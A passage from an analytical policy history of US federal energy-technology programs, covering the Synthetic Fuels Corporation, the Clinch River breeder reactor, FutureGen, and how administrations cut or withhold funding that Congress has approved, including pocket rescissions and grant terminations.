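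The Reagan administration's hostility explains less than it first seems to. Its Energy Department signed all three of the early guarantees, and in early 1983 the administration wanted to keep the corporation's existing funding level. It did not propose cancelling $9 billion until 1984. The administration hurt the program mainly by delaying it. If a full board had signed contracts for several big plants in early 1981, the government would have owed that money, and more towns and companies would have had a stake in the program. Landsberg and Coda thought the delay might have been lucky, since without it the government could have ended up either paying off guarantees on unfinished plants or adding subsidies to complete them.

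Deficits help explain why Congress acted in 1984 and 1985, because the corporation's billions of unspent dollars were an obvious target. But Congress kept many other programs during those years, and this one was especially vulnerable to deficit cutting because it had few plants and few people depended on it. Of these explanations, poor management is the least likely to have been enough by itself, since presidents can replace directors and agencies often survive scandals. Mismanagement did make the corporation harder to defend in the year Congress first cut its budget.

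A better-run corporation with a more supportive president would probably have lasted longer and built more plants, but it would still have missed its targets by a wide margin. A program with no production target and a budget of perhaps $3 billion might have survived. Some opponents were willing to accept such a program. The League of Conservation Voters supported the $10 billion cut in 1984 partly because it thought the remaining $3.3 billion was more than enough to test every technology whose sponsors wanted help.

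### The Great Plains plant

Defenders of federal spending on synthetic fuels can point to the Great Plains plant, although its main backer was the Energy Department, not the corporation. Five energy companies finished the plant in December 1984 for about $2 billion, using $1.54 billion in federally guaranteed loans and $493 million of their own money. According to Time, the plant employed 973 workers, and the nearby town of Beulah had grown from 1,300 people in 1977 to 5,600.

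The plant worked, but its gas cost too much. By June 1985 its owners were receiving about $5.80 per thousand cubic feet, while the market price was below $3. The corporation negotiated a rescue package with up to $720 million in price guarantees. The Energy Department rejected it on July 30, and two days later the owners defaulted. The department then had to pay $1.64 billion, including interest, to settle the loan.

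The department also kept the plant running. Over the next three years, the plant produced an average of 138 million cubic feet of gas a day, slightly more than it was designed to, although it had trouble with sulfur pollution. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) reported that revenues exceeded expenses by $110 million, not counting depreciation. That figure overstates the plant's commercial strength, because about 90% of the revenue came from pipeline companies that had signed 25-year contracts to buy its gas at above-market prices.

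In October 1988 the department sold Great Plains to Basin Electric, a North Dakota power cooperative. The department valued the deal at about $600 million, but GAO valued it at about $203 million. On GAO's figure, taxpayers lost roughly $1.4 billion. The government and GAO forecast that the new owner would run out of cash between 1991 and 1994, but the plant was still producing gas in 2009. Its survival depended largely on the government absorbing most of the construction cost, which left the owner to cover only operating costs.

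Union Oil's shale plant, which also had an early federal guarantee, did much worse. Technical problems held back production for years. The company, by then called Unocal, closed the plant in 1991 because it was still losing money even with a guaranteed price of at least $42.50 a barrel (Oil & Gas Journal, *Unocal to Close Sole U.S. Commercial Oil Shale Plant*, 1991). The guarantee protected taxpayers well because the government paid only for oil the plant produced.

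### Was it worth buying as insurance?

Supporters of the corporation argued that its plants were a form of insurance. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, so the later fall in oil prices does not prove that preparing for expensive oil was a mistake. The subsidies also came due in years when the country could afford them. If the United States imports 5 million barrels a day and the price falls from $60 to $30, importers save about $55 billion a year, a hundred times the $548 million that the government owes the plant with the $60 guarantee.

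But if oil rises to $90, the same plant saves the country $548 million while the import bill grows by $55 billion. One plant would offset about 1% of that increase, so the insurance would be worth little unless companies could quickly build many more. Rothberg expected the first plants to take five to seven years to reach full production and supply reliable information, and companies would then need years to build copies. An oil reserve, by contrast, can release fuel within weeks.

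The stronger version of the argument was that the government should build plants to learn from them. In 1980, some experts had recommended plants large enough to reveal engineering, health and cost problems, but too small to add much to the fuel supply. Such a program would have provided the knowledge needed to expand later without paying for large volumes of expensive fuel. Landsberg and Coda asked in 1983 whether it was time to switch to that approach, and Landsberg still thought in 1986 that abolishing the corporation could prove unwise. The Heritage Foundation, which thought the government should stay out of commercial plants, also accepted a modest program to test the technology.

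The corporation's own plans were much more expensive. In 1984 it hoped to commit up to $14.8 billion to about 12 projects producing 132,000 barrels a day. If the projects used all the money and ran at full capacity for ten years, the subsidy would come to about $31 a barrel, more than oil cost at the time.

The closest thing to a later cost-benefit study is the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Fossil Energy Programs* (2001), which examined Energy Department research from 1978 to 2000 but not the corporation's awards. The department spent $6.1 billion, in 1999 dollars, on technologies for converting and using coal. The council's committee found that, with a couple of exceptions, companies had not adopted these technologies widely enough to produce significant economic benefits. It still thought the technologies offered important options and useful knowledge, especially if oil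 and gas prices rose and stayed high.

When oil did pass $100 a barrel in 2008, American companies responded mainly by fracturing rock to reach ordinary oil and gas, not by building synthetic fuel plants. By the council's figures, the department had spent $137 million on a program on gas trapped in eastern shale and $2.3 billion, almost 17 times as much, on turning coal directly into liquid fuel. How much the shale program contributed to the later boom is disputed, but the government had put most of the money it spent to insure against expensive oil into a technology the country ended up not needing.

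## Why did it take Congress so long to stop the Clinch River reactor?

Congress authorized the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in 1970 and kept paying for it until 1983, although the reason for building it had largely disappeared by the project's fifth year. By 1983 the project had cost $1.6 billion, and workers had cleared trees from the site in Tennessee but had not started on the reactor. The project lasted thirteen years, compared with six for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980.

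### A reactor for a uranium shortage

Ordinary nuclear plants run mainly on uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A breeder reactor surrounds its core with a blanket of the common form, uranium-238. Fast neutrons from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium, which operators can extract and use as fuel, so the reactor makes more fuel than it burns. But plutonium is toxic, expensive to handle and usable in bombs, and the reactor needs a coolant such as liquid sodium, which reacts violently with water. A breeder is worth these drawbacks only if uranium is scarce.

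In the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to need breeder reactors, because it forecast that the country would have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and would soon run out of affordable uranium. The country ended up with 103. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, adds that the commission had finished most of its original work and needed a large new project to justify its budget.

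Henry Sokolski, who worked to kill the reactor as a Senate aide, argues that Richard Nixon backed it mainly for political reasons. Congress was turning against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted, and Sokolski sees the breeder as Nixon's chance to show that the White House could still push through a big technology project. David Freeman, a Nixon adviser, recalled Nixon asking the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, whether the breeder would be another supersonic transport. Seaborg said it would not, and Nixon replied that they would go ahead anyway. The airliner cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress authorized the breeder in June 1970, almost a year before it rejected the plane.

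The breeder also looked cheap. Early estimates put its cost at $400 million. Electric utilities pledged $257 million of that, and the 1970 law limited the federal contribution to half of the plant's capital cost.

### From $700 million to $4 billion

Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican who chaired the Senate's nuclear regulation subcommittee, went through the estimates in the final debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1983):

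| Date of estimate | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1970 | $700 million |
| August 1974 | $1.7 billion |
| 1975 | $1.9 billion |
| April 1977 | $2.2 billion |
| December 1980 | $3.2 billion |
| October 1983 | $4.0 billion |

Simpson started from $700 million, while other speakers used the earlier $400 million. In 1982, GAO put the cost of building the plant and running it for five years much higher, at $8.8 billion, but that included $3.9 billion in interest on government borrowing.

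In late 1975 Congress removed the 50% limit on the federal share. The utilities' pledge stayed at $257 million, so taxpayers became responsible for almost every later increase. By 1983 the pledge covered about 6% of the estimated cost.

Supporters blamed the increases on Congress, which reopened the question every year and left the project's engineers waiting. The Heritage Foundation's *Privatizing Federal Energy Research* (1983) agreed that this wavering had helped raise the cost, even though Heritage opposed the reactor. Delay did cost money, but the estimate had already reached $1.7 billion in 1974, more than two years before any president tried to stop the project. Inflation is a better explanation, since consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1970 and 1983, enough to turn $700 million into $1.8 billion. After inflation, the reactor's cost roughly doubled, much less than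 the sixfold increase its opponents quoted.

Meanwhile the uranium shortage never came. Growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year in the 1960s to less than 3%, utilities stopped ordering nuclear plants, and miners found more uranium. According to Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982), breeders would become competitive only when uranium reached $120 to $280 a pound, but the Energy Department expected it to cost $48 in 1995. The Congressional Research Service thought breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020.

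### Carter, Baker and the narrow votes

Jimmy Carter was the first president to try to end the project. In November 1977 he vetoed a bill that authorized money for it, but Congress kept appropriating funds. In a later statement, *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement on Action by the Senate* (The American Presidency Project), Carter called the reactor "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complained that the law compelled the government to spend $15 million a month on it, which amounts to $180 million a year.

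Ronald Reagan supported the reactor, and after the Republicans won the Senate in 1980, Howard Baker of Tennessee became majority leader. Sokolski describes how Baker secured votes in the Senate while many House members supported the reactor in return for public works in their own districts. Members who considered switching worried about losing those projects. The reactor's supporters also included the AFL-CIO, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the NAACP.

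Even so, the margins were thin from the start of Reagan's term:

| Date | Who voted | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | House science committee | 22–18 | To end funding |
| November 4, 1981 | Senate | 48–46 | Against halving the year's money |
| December 14, 1982 | House | 217–196 | To delete everything except termination costs |
| December 16, 1982 | Senate | 49–48 | To restore the money |
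| October 26, 1983 | Senate | 56–40 | Against a final $1.5 billion |

The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* called the committee vote a major setback for the administration, but the vote was not binding. In the fall of 1982, House leaders put off a floor vote until after the election by passing a stopgap funding bill that allowed no amendments. That December the House voted against the reactor and the Senate kept it by one vote. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to fund engineering and site preparation but not construction (League of Conservation Voters, 1982).

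### Conservatives change sides

Until 1981 most of the reactor's opponents were Democrats who worried about the environment or nuclear weapons. Conservatives generally treated a vote for Clinch River as a vote for nuclear power. The Heritage Foundation, which supported the project, then hired Sokolski, who opposed it. When Heritage's research director asked him for an explanation, Sokolski asked why Heritage was backing the most expensive public works project in the country in the home state of Howard Baker, whom its staff disliked. Heritage soon reversed its position, and other conservative groups followed.

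In 1982, Science reported a similar claim, that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for pushing through a tax increase. Sokolski played down that motive at the time, telling the magazine that the main objection was government waste. His later account gives the dislike of Baker much more weight. Both motives probably mattered, since Heritage had published detailed, principled objections to federal demonstration plants.

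Once conservatives joined the opposition, the National Taxpayers Union and the editorial page of The Wall Street Journal criticized the reactor's cost, while environmental groups focused on plutonium. Gordon Humphrey, a conservative Republican from New Hampshire, led the Senate campaign against it with Democrats such as Dale Bumpers of Arkansas. An executive at Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, privately gave Sokolski technical advice because he feared that the breeder's costs would lead to a government takeover of the whole nuclear industry.

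In December 1982 Congress told the Energy Department to look for more private money. In August 1983 the department proposed that Congress provide $1.5 billion at once and the private sector $1 billion. The utilities already owed $175 million of the private share, including interest. Investors would buy $150 million in shares, and the project would borrow the other $675 million and repay it by selling about $1 billion of federally guaranteed bonds. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the shareholders would earn about 37% after tax, and that the plan would cost taxpayers $248 million more than paying for the reactor directly.

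The plan would also have ended the annual votes, and its long-term contracts with investors would have made cancellation more expensive. Humphrey, an opponent, warned senators that the plan would permanently end their oversight of the project.

Some members who had previously voted for the reactor opposed the plan. Roger Jepsen, an Iowa Republican, said he had voted for the project in 1982 to give the energy secretary time to find private money, and was now voting against it because the government still carried the risk. Sokolski adds that an Energy Department film of concrete exploding on contact with liquid sodium frightened some supporters, but this account rests on one unnamed staff member's memory.

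The administration also offered contracts in return for votes. Mervyn Dymally, a California Democrat, wanted $150 million in contracts for minority-owned firms in exchange for support from some Black members of the House. The Energy Department offered $100 million. Dymally's aide pointed out that such firms had received only $1.6 million of the $1.6 billion spent by then.

On October 26, 1983, the Senate rejected the $1.5 billion. The House had already passed its version of the bill without any money for the reactor, so the Senate vote ended the project. Sokolski says all 16 deciding votes came from former supporters. But 16 was the margin, and opponents had gained only eight votes since December.

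### Cohen and Noll's explanation

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll and their colleagues made Clinch River one of six case studies in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), a book on federal efforts to develop commercial technology. They asked why such programs so often continue after the evidence has turned against them, and explained it by the order in which costs and benefits reach politicians.

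Early on, a project employs few people and officials know little about what it will cost. Cancelling it would be cheap, but nobody has a strong reason to. As engineers finish designs and place orders, companies in more places come to rely on the work, and the engineering reveals the project's problems. By the time officials learn that the project is a bad investment, cancelling it means laying off workers and admitting that the money was wasted. Members of Congress feel those losses immediately, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. Projects therefore tend to continue well past the point at which a comparison of costs and benefits would have justified stopping them.

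By the final debate over the Clinch River reactor, contractors had made more than 70% of the hardware, although the site was little more than a clearing. In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, a newspaper interview with Michaud, Cohen said the project had subcontractors all over the country. Cohen thought the government should have gone back to small-scale research by the mid-1970s, when the forecasts behind the breeder had failed. Instead, the reactor's growing cost took money from that research.

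Cohen also said scientists go along with this because people who run small projects expect to lose their funding eventually, so they try to make a project big enough that nobody can easily stop it.

Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, gives another reason why governments make one large bet where the Manhattan Project made several. In a commercial field, officials who drop a weak technology are responsible for a particular company's failure. They prefer not to choose losers, so they avoid backing rival technologies.

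The six cases did not all turn out the same way:

| Program | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Communications satellites | Large commercial success, but the government ended the program early |
| Solar cells | Technical success with a small market at the time, also ended early |
| Supersonic airliner | Congress stopped federal funding in 1971 |
| Space shuttle | Flew, but took money from space science and never won the expected commercial business |
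| Breeder reactor | Congress stopped it in 1983 |
| Synthetic fuels | Congress closed the corporation after six years |

Cohen counted the last four as failures. The standard was whether officials changed course once they learned that a technology was unlikely to work, so a program could fail commercially and still be a reasonable experiment.

The two successes, the satellite and solar cell programs, complicate the idea that politics keeps projects alive too long. Noll says the government cancelled them prematurely because the new technologies had begun to create losers. A satellite that works well, for example, threatens companies that carry messages some other way, and those companies have lobbyists. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, expected later technology programs to lose support for the same reason. Congress stopped the supersonic airliner before any aircraft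 was ready to fly, so that program does not fit the pattern neatly either. The cases suggest that a program's survival depends heavily on who would lose from its ending or its success, and only loosely on its results. Because these six programs were chosen for their size and fame, they cannot show how often this happens.

### When is it too late to stop?

Strom Thurmond of South Carolina told the Senate that abandoning the reactor would throw away $5.3 billion, including $3.8 billion spent on earlier breeder research. This was the sunk-cost fallacy. Only future costs mattered to the decision, because the $5.3 billion was already spent and the research results would still exist if Congress cancelled the reactor.

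Suppose a finished plant would be worth $1.5 billion to the country, and its estimated total cost has risen to $3 billion. If the government has spent $1.2 billion, it needs another $1.8 billion to finish, so stopping saves $300 million. If it has already spent $2 billion, it needs only $1 billion more, so finishing leaves it $500 million better off than stopping. The country should never have started the project in either case, but in the second it learned the true cost too late to gain by stopping. Finishing becomes the better choice once spending passes $1.5 billion, so a contractor who can hide the overrun until then will get the plant finished even if Congress is perfectly rational.

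Stopping also costs money. If settling with contractors and closing the project in the first case would cost $400 million, finishing would be slightly better, because it would lose $300 million.

In 1983, finishing the Clinch River reactor would have cost about $2.5 billion more, and senators estimated that closing the project down would cost $300 million to $500 million. Finishing therefore made sense only if the reactor would be worth at least $2 billion. Humphrey added that running it for thirty years would also require a reprocessing plant and a fuel factory, each costing about $1 billion. Breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020, so most of the reactor's value would have been experience that nobody could use for decades. Supporters replied that France, Japan and the Soviet Union were building breeders and that the Middle East might cut off oil again. But Clinch River would have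 produced electricity, and the country used little of its oil to generate electricity.

Spending normally brings a project closer to completion, which strengthens the case for finishing it. At Clinch River, the remaining cost grew from $700 million in 1970 to $2.5 billion in 1983, despite $1.6 billion of spending. Sokolski graphed the department's forecasts and found that the reactor was always about seven years from completion. When Humphrey's side put the graph in the Congressional Record, the reactor's supporters, who usually answered everything, did not reply.

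### FutureGen and a mistake about inflation

The Energy Department ended FutureGen much faster, but for a bad reason. It announced the project in 2003 as a $1 billion coal power plant that would capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide and store it underground. A group of coal and power companies agreed to pay 26% of the cost. In December 2007 the group chose a site in Mattoon, Illinois, and the next month the department withdrew, saying the cost had nearly doubled.

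GAO's *Clean Coal* (2009) found that the department had compared an original estimate of $950 million in constant 2004 dollars with a new estimate of $1.8 billion that included inflation through 2017. Chemistry World reported that the new estimate came to about $1.3 billion in comparable dollars, an increase of 39%. On that basis, the department's 74% share would have grown by about $260 million, not $630 million.

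Costs were rising, with cement about 30% more expensive than two years earlier, so a department worried about its budget had good reason to review the project. But its own staff had examined 13 ways of cutting the cost, some of which would have saved $30 million to $55 million each, and the department did not compare the costs, benefits and risks of these options with those of cancelling. It planned instead to help pay for carbon capture at several commercial plants, with industry covering at least half the cost, but received only a few applications. GAO said that the department had no sound basis for its decision, but did not say that the original project deserved to continue.

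The Obama administration revived FutureGen in 2010 as a different project to refit an old Illinois power station using $1 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus law. The money had to be spent by September 2015. In February of that year the department gave up because the builders could not meet the deadline.

FutureGen's first cancellation came before construction had begun and while most of the money was still unspent, which is a good time to cancel under the sunk-cost rule. Clinch River's opponents had the better argument, but they needed years to persuade Congress to stop the reactor.

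### What single-site projects share

Congress also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator being built in Texas, in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. About two dozen states competed for it in the late 1980s, which gave their members of Congress a reason to support it until the government chose Texas in 1988. The estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion, and foreign governments contributed much less than planned. Unlike the reactor, the collider still had a clear scientific purpose when it was cancelled, so a good purpose is not enough to protect a project when its cost rises.

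Half a reactor or half an accelerator ring is useless. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation could respond to bad news by backing four plants instead of twelve, but the managers of a single plant have few ways to spend less without abandoning it. Opponents therefore get a yes-or-no vote and a single cost figure that journalists can compare with the original promise. This helps explain how a project can survive for years by one or two votes and then be cancelled all at once.

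A project's site also gives it unusually committed defenders. Clinch River, in Tennessee, had Senator Howard Baker, and two of the four House members who asked GAO to investigate the FutureGen decision came from Illinois, where that plant was to be built. A powerful defender can keep a project alive for a long time, but the project then depends on that person's influence and attracts that person's enemies. Baker had to persuade senators whose states had much less to gain. Contracts in other states helped, but not enough to save the reactor.

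Clinch River's opponents also benefited because the Energy Department ran its basic breeder research as a separate, larger program, which Humphrey promised to keep supporting. Senators could therefore vote against the reactor without voting against breeder technology.

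## How can a new administration undo a program that Congress has funded?

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Clinch River reactor both ended with votes in Congress. A president who opposes a program but lacks the votes to end it, or doesn't want to wait for them, can use the executive branch to weaken it in other ways. Ronald Reagan's administration did this to energy research from 1981, and Donald Trump's has done it since 2025.

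### Asking for less

A president can start by asking Congress for a smaller budget, which requires no one's approval. Congress can reject the request, but it still lowers the starting point for negotiation. If a program has $100 million and the president asks for $25 million, its supporters can win twice what the president requested and still lose half the program's budget.

In the 1980s, Reagan asked for deep cuts to solar and conservation research, and Congress usually appropriated more than he wanted but far less than the programs had received under Jimmy Carter. The best-known example is the Solar Energy Research Institute, a federal laboratory that had opened in Colorado in 1977. In 1981 the administration forced out its director, Denis Hayes, and the institute lost more than half its budget and laid off hundreds of people. Congress could add money back in later years, but it could not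 easily bring back researchers who had taken other jobs. The institute survived with a narrower mission and became the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 1991.

Fossil fuel research shrank too. The National Research Council found that its budget fell very rapidly in 1982 because of the new administration's energy policies and falling oil prices. Average spending on the 22 fossil programs it studied dropped from about $750 million a year in fiscal 1978–1985 to $300 million in 1986–2000, in 1999 dollars. Congress wrote most of the 1982 budget in 1981, when oil prices were at their peak, so the change of policy probably mattered more at first than falling prices did. The administration said it objected to government doing industry's work. The fossil cuts fit that explanation better than they fit a simple dislike of solar power, although the administration made an exception for the Clinch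 River reactor.

### Fewer people, slower spending

An administration can also leave a program's top job empty, which takes even less effort than a budget request. The Senate can reject a nominee but cannot make the president name one. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation lacked a working board for about a year and a half, and CAISI's leadership has also been vacant. An acting director can keep an office open but has less authority to make long-term commitments.

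Staff cuts take more work, though an administration can make many of them without Congress. In 2025 the Energy Department dismissed recent hires, who have little job protection, and offered other employees pay through September if they agreed to resign. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability*, which criticizes the changes, reports that 3,051 employees took the offer and that the department lost nearly a third of its workforce in total in a year.

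An appropriation does not protect a program's staff from layoffs. GAO reviewed layoffs at three Department of Homeland Security oversight offices in July 2025 and found them legal as long as the department spent the savings on other things the appropriation allowed, according to Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster*. GAO did find a violation when the Institute of Museum and Library Services cut back its functions. Employees can challenge layoffs through their unions and the courts, but a program may have lost its specialists by the time they win.

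Agencies obligate money more slowly when they lose staff, but they can also slow down on purpose. GAO accepts delays that come from the practical work of running a program, and in 2021 it accepted the Biden administration's pause in building the border wall on those grounds. It does not accept delays made only because the administration dislikes a program, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

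In *Department of Energy* (2025), GAO concluded that the department had broken the law by delaying fiscal 2025 money that Congress had provided for energy improvements in schools. The department had already held two rounds of grants and obligated most of the money for fiscal 2022 through 2024. It announced a third round in 2025 but then held back the awards to check whether they fit the new administration's policies. GAO issued its decision on July 31, ten months into the fiscal year.

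An administration can also spend an appropriation on things other than those Congress chose. Congress funded fiscal 2025 with a stopgap that kept most Energy Department programs at their 2024 amounts. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) found that the amounts the department reported as enacted were different. S&P Global reported that spending appeared to exceed the limits in five of the six accounts GAO examined. For geothermal energy, the department offered $146.5 million when Congress had provided $118 million, according to Rep. Kaptur's office (2026). GAO said the department should report a violation if it had overspent. GAO issued its decision in June 2026, more than eight months after the fiscal year ended.

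### Closing offices and cancelling awards

In late 2025 the Energy Department announced a reorganization that dismantled nine offices, including the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which helped pay for first-of-a-kind plants, and offices that handled the electric grid and the factories that make energy equipment. The 1977 law that created the department lets the secretary merge or close offices, except those the law itself established. Congress can protect a newer office by writing it into law or by barring the department from using funds to close it. If the department ignores those limits, anyone with a strong enough stake can sue.

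Some of the changes had support outside the administration. The fusion industry had long wanted an office of its own, and the Federation of American Scientists thought it could make sense to combine the geothermal and fossil fuel offices, whose technology overlaps. The federation's main objection was that the department would have hardly anyone left to run large demonstration projects.

Closing an office does not cancel its contracts, so in October 2025 the department also announced that it was ending 321 awards worth about $7.5 billion. A leaked list suggested that the total could reach 647 awards worth more than $20 billion. Federal grant rules allow an agency to end an award that no longer fits its priorities if the award's terms permit it. The recipient can appeal to the agency or go to court.

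Which court hears the case matters a great deal. A federal district court can order an agency to reinstate a grant, but the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government, generally awards only money, sometimes years later. A company that wins damages in 2029 will probably have abandoned its plant long before. The administration therefore benefits if judges treat terminations as contract disputes.

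Recipients have won several cases, but the victories are limited:

- In June 2026 a federal judge overturned the department's cancellation of 11 grants, as DiGangi (2026), in *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*, reported. The projects were in five states that had voted for Kamala Harris, and the plaintiffs argued that the department had chosen them for that reason. The grants were worth about 1% as much as the awards terminated in October.
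- On August 4 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on $20 billion in climate grants that the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to reclaim. According to Lawrence (2026), in *$20B in federal climate grants unblocked by appeals court*, a divided court held that the agency could not do so over a policy disagreement alone. Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* noted that this reversed a decision by a smaller panel of the same court, which had sided with the administration in September 2025.
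- Three days later an appeals court ruled that agencies could not freeze grants from the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act all at once. But it also said that courts could not force them to pay the grants out, as Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reported.

Blanket freezes are hard to defend in court. An agency has a better chance if it ends awards one at a time and gives a reason for each.

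### The administration's case

Trump campaigned in 2024 on taking back unspent money from the 2022 law, and he won. If a new president had to carry out every spending decision of the last one, elections would change much less than voters expect. Congress also usually leaves the choice of grant recipients to the agency, so it is normal for a new administration to choose differently.

Some awards also looked weak. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that projects had missed milestones, would not be economically viable and would lose taxpayers' money. He said many cancellations were mutual decisions with the recipients, and that the country needed "things that will fly on their own". C3 News Mag's *DOE’s Grant Terminations and the Role of the Government in Energy R&D*, published by a conservative climate group, reviewed the leaked list and largely agreed. It argued that governments should pay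 for research whose benefits spread beyond the company doing it, and perhaps for the first plant of a new kind. The list included factories for batteries and efficient windows, which are established products, and billions of dollars for states to build power lines, which permits hold up more than a lack of research does. C3 News Mag thought it was worth funding another project on the list, a test of an unproven multi-day battery that came with a requirement to share the results.

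The history of Clinch River partly supports the administration, because officials who start a project are slow to admit that it has failed, and a new administration has no such attachment. But the department did not publish detailed reasons for individual terminations, and even C3 News Mag found it hard to judge whether its criteria made economic sense. FutureGen shows that a department can cancel a project because of a faulty comparison that nobody has checked. The more than 300 awards on the list almost certainly include both good and bad projects, and without published reasons nobody can tell how well the department separated them.

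Winning an election gives a president a stronger case for asking Congress to change the energy laws than for cancelling money that Congress has declined to cancel, because voters also elected the members of Congress who passed those laws. Trump did ask Congress, and in 2025 it repealed or shortened many of the energy tax credits and cancelled a good deal of unspent money.

### Withholding money until it expires

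Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes two ways the law lets a president hold money back. One is the rescission process, which has a 45-day limit and can be used for any reason, including policy. The other is a deferral, which delays spending to prepare for contingencies or to save money through greater efficiency, and cannot run past the end of the fiscal year. GAO reviews the special messages that both require and can sue an agency that keeps money it should have released.

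Presidents have rarely gotten much from this process. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) found that in 2025 Trump became the first president since 1992 to get a rescission bill passed this way.

A president can get around Congress with a pocket rescission, which means proposing to cancel money so late that it expires before the 45 days Congress has to consider the proposal are up. Suppose an agency has $100 million that expires on September 30. If the president proposes cancelling it in May and Congress does nothing, the agency gets the money back during the summer and still has time to sign contracts. If the president waits until September 25 and Congress does nothing, the money expires five days later and the agency loses it.

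In August 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first time a president had done so in nearly 50 years. GAO (2025) calculated that Congress's 45 days to consider the request would end on October 23, more than three weeks after the money expired. A district judge ruled on September 3 that the administration had to spend the money, and an appeals court refused to lift the order. On September 26 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding it, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts*. The Court did not decide whether the pocket rescission was legal, but it thought the groups bringing the case probably had no right to sue, and it gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

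Trump did it again on September 25, 2026, this time mainly with domestic money. The message covered 11 accounts, and most of the cuts fell on services for refugees and unaccompanied migrant children (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the president could not hold the money past its expiration. Several states, housing groups and education grant recipients sued, and by October 2 one judge had paused the deadline for $56 million in housing counseling grants (Roll Call, 2026, *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback*). The administration will find it harder to rely on the president's foreign affairs powers in these cases.

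The White House budget office points out that the 1974 law's section on deferrals forbids withholding money past the end of the fiscal year, while its section on rescissions does not. It argues that Congress would have included the ban there if it had wanted one, as No Labels' *What Are “Pocket Rescissions,” and Are They Legal* explains. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* adds that the president withholds the money only temporarily, while Congress considers the request. GAO disagrees, citing the law's requirement that the money "shall be made available" unless Congress passes a rescission.

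GAO has the stronger argument. A deferral needs a fixed end date because nothing else in the law would end it. A rescission proposal already ends after 45 days, and the president must then release the money. On the White House's reading, a president could avoid that duty every September by waiting long enough to propose a rescission, even though Congress wrote the law to stop presidents from refusing to spend. But GAO's opinions do not bind the White House. When GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money from a $5 billion program for electric vehicle chargers, the budget office disagreed, as the Washington Examiner's *GAO finds Trump violated law by withholding congressionally appropriated funds* reported.

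Congress could settle whether pocket rescissions are legal. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, has proposed requiring the White House to release money at least 90 days before it expires, and Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, has called pocket rescissions illegal. But Republican leaders rejected a ban on rescission requests made in the last quarter of the fiscal year and declined to extend the deadline for the foreign aid cancelled in 2025, according to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026). Congress can also reduce the risk by giving a program money that stays available for several years, since a pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire.

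### Why unobligated money goes first

Suppose a hostile administration took over the imaginary Grid Storage Office at the end of its first year, after it had signed its first contract. The new officials would face different obstacles for each part of the $10 billion:

| Money | Amount | What the administration has to do | Who can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized, never appropriated | $9 billion | Nothing | Congress, by appropriating it |
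| Appropriated, not obligated | $600 million | Win a rescission, or delay until the money lapses | Congress, GAO |
| Obligated, not yet paid | $320 million | Terminate the contract | The builder, in court |
| Paid | $80 million | Show that the builder misspent it | The builder, in court |

The $600 million is vulnerable because no company has a contract for it yet. A company that hoped to win the next contract has no agreement to enforce and cannot prove that it would have won. Congress can also cancel this money easily, because it can claim the savings without closing a plant or laying off a construction crew.

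The Biden administration's energy programs left a lot of money in these exposed stages. Fahs, Propp and White (2025), who had all worked at the Energy Department under Biden, interviewed more than 80 people to find out why. The government had obligated about $97 billion in grants by January 2025, a large share of it in the administration's last days. The Energy Department had paid out only 5% of its money from the 2021 law after three years, compared with about 7% of $36.7 billion in a single year under the 2009 stimulus law. One office expected about three-quarters of its projects to begin construction in 2029 or later, after a second Biden term would have ended.

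The interviewees mostly blamed the delay on caution and process. Agencies had no short list of priorities, and too many officials had to approve each decision. Staff feared another Solyndra, the solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Applicants had to satisfy rules on environmental review, wages and American-made materials, and the department was slow to hire. Fahs and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with 2009 is not entirely fair, because Congress designed the stimulus to spend money quickly in a recession and the later laws to fund longer-term projects. Some of the delay therefore came from the kind of plants the laws were meant to support, and better management would not have removed it.

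The slow pace also hurt the program politically. The administration had expected new factories and jobs to win over Republicans in the places that received them, but only a handful of projects had broken ground when it left office.

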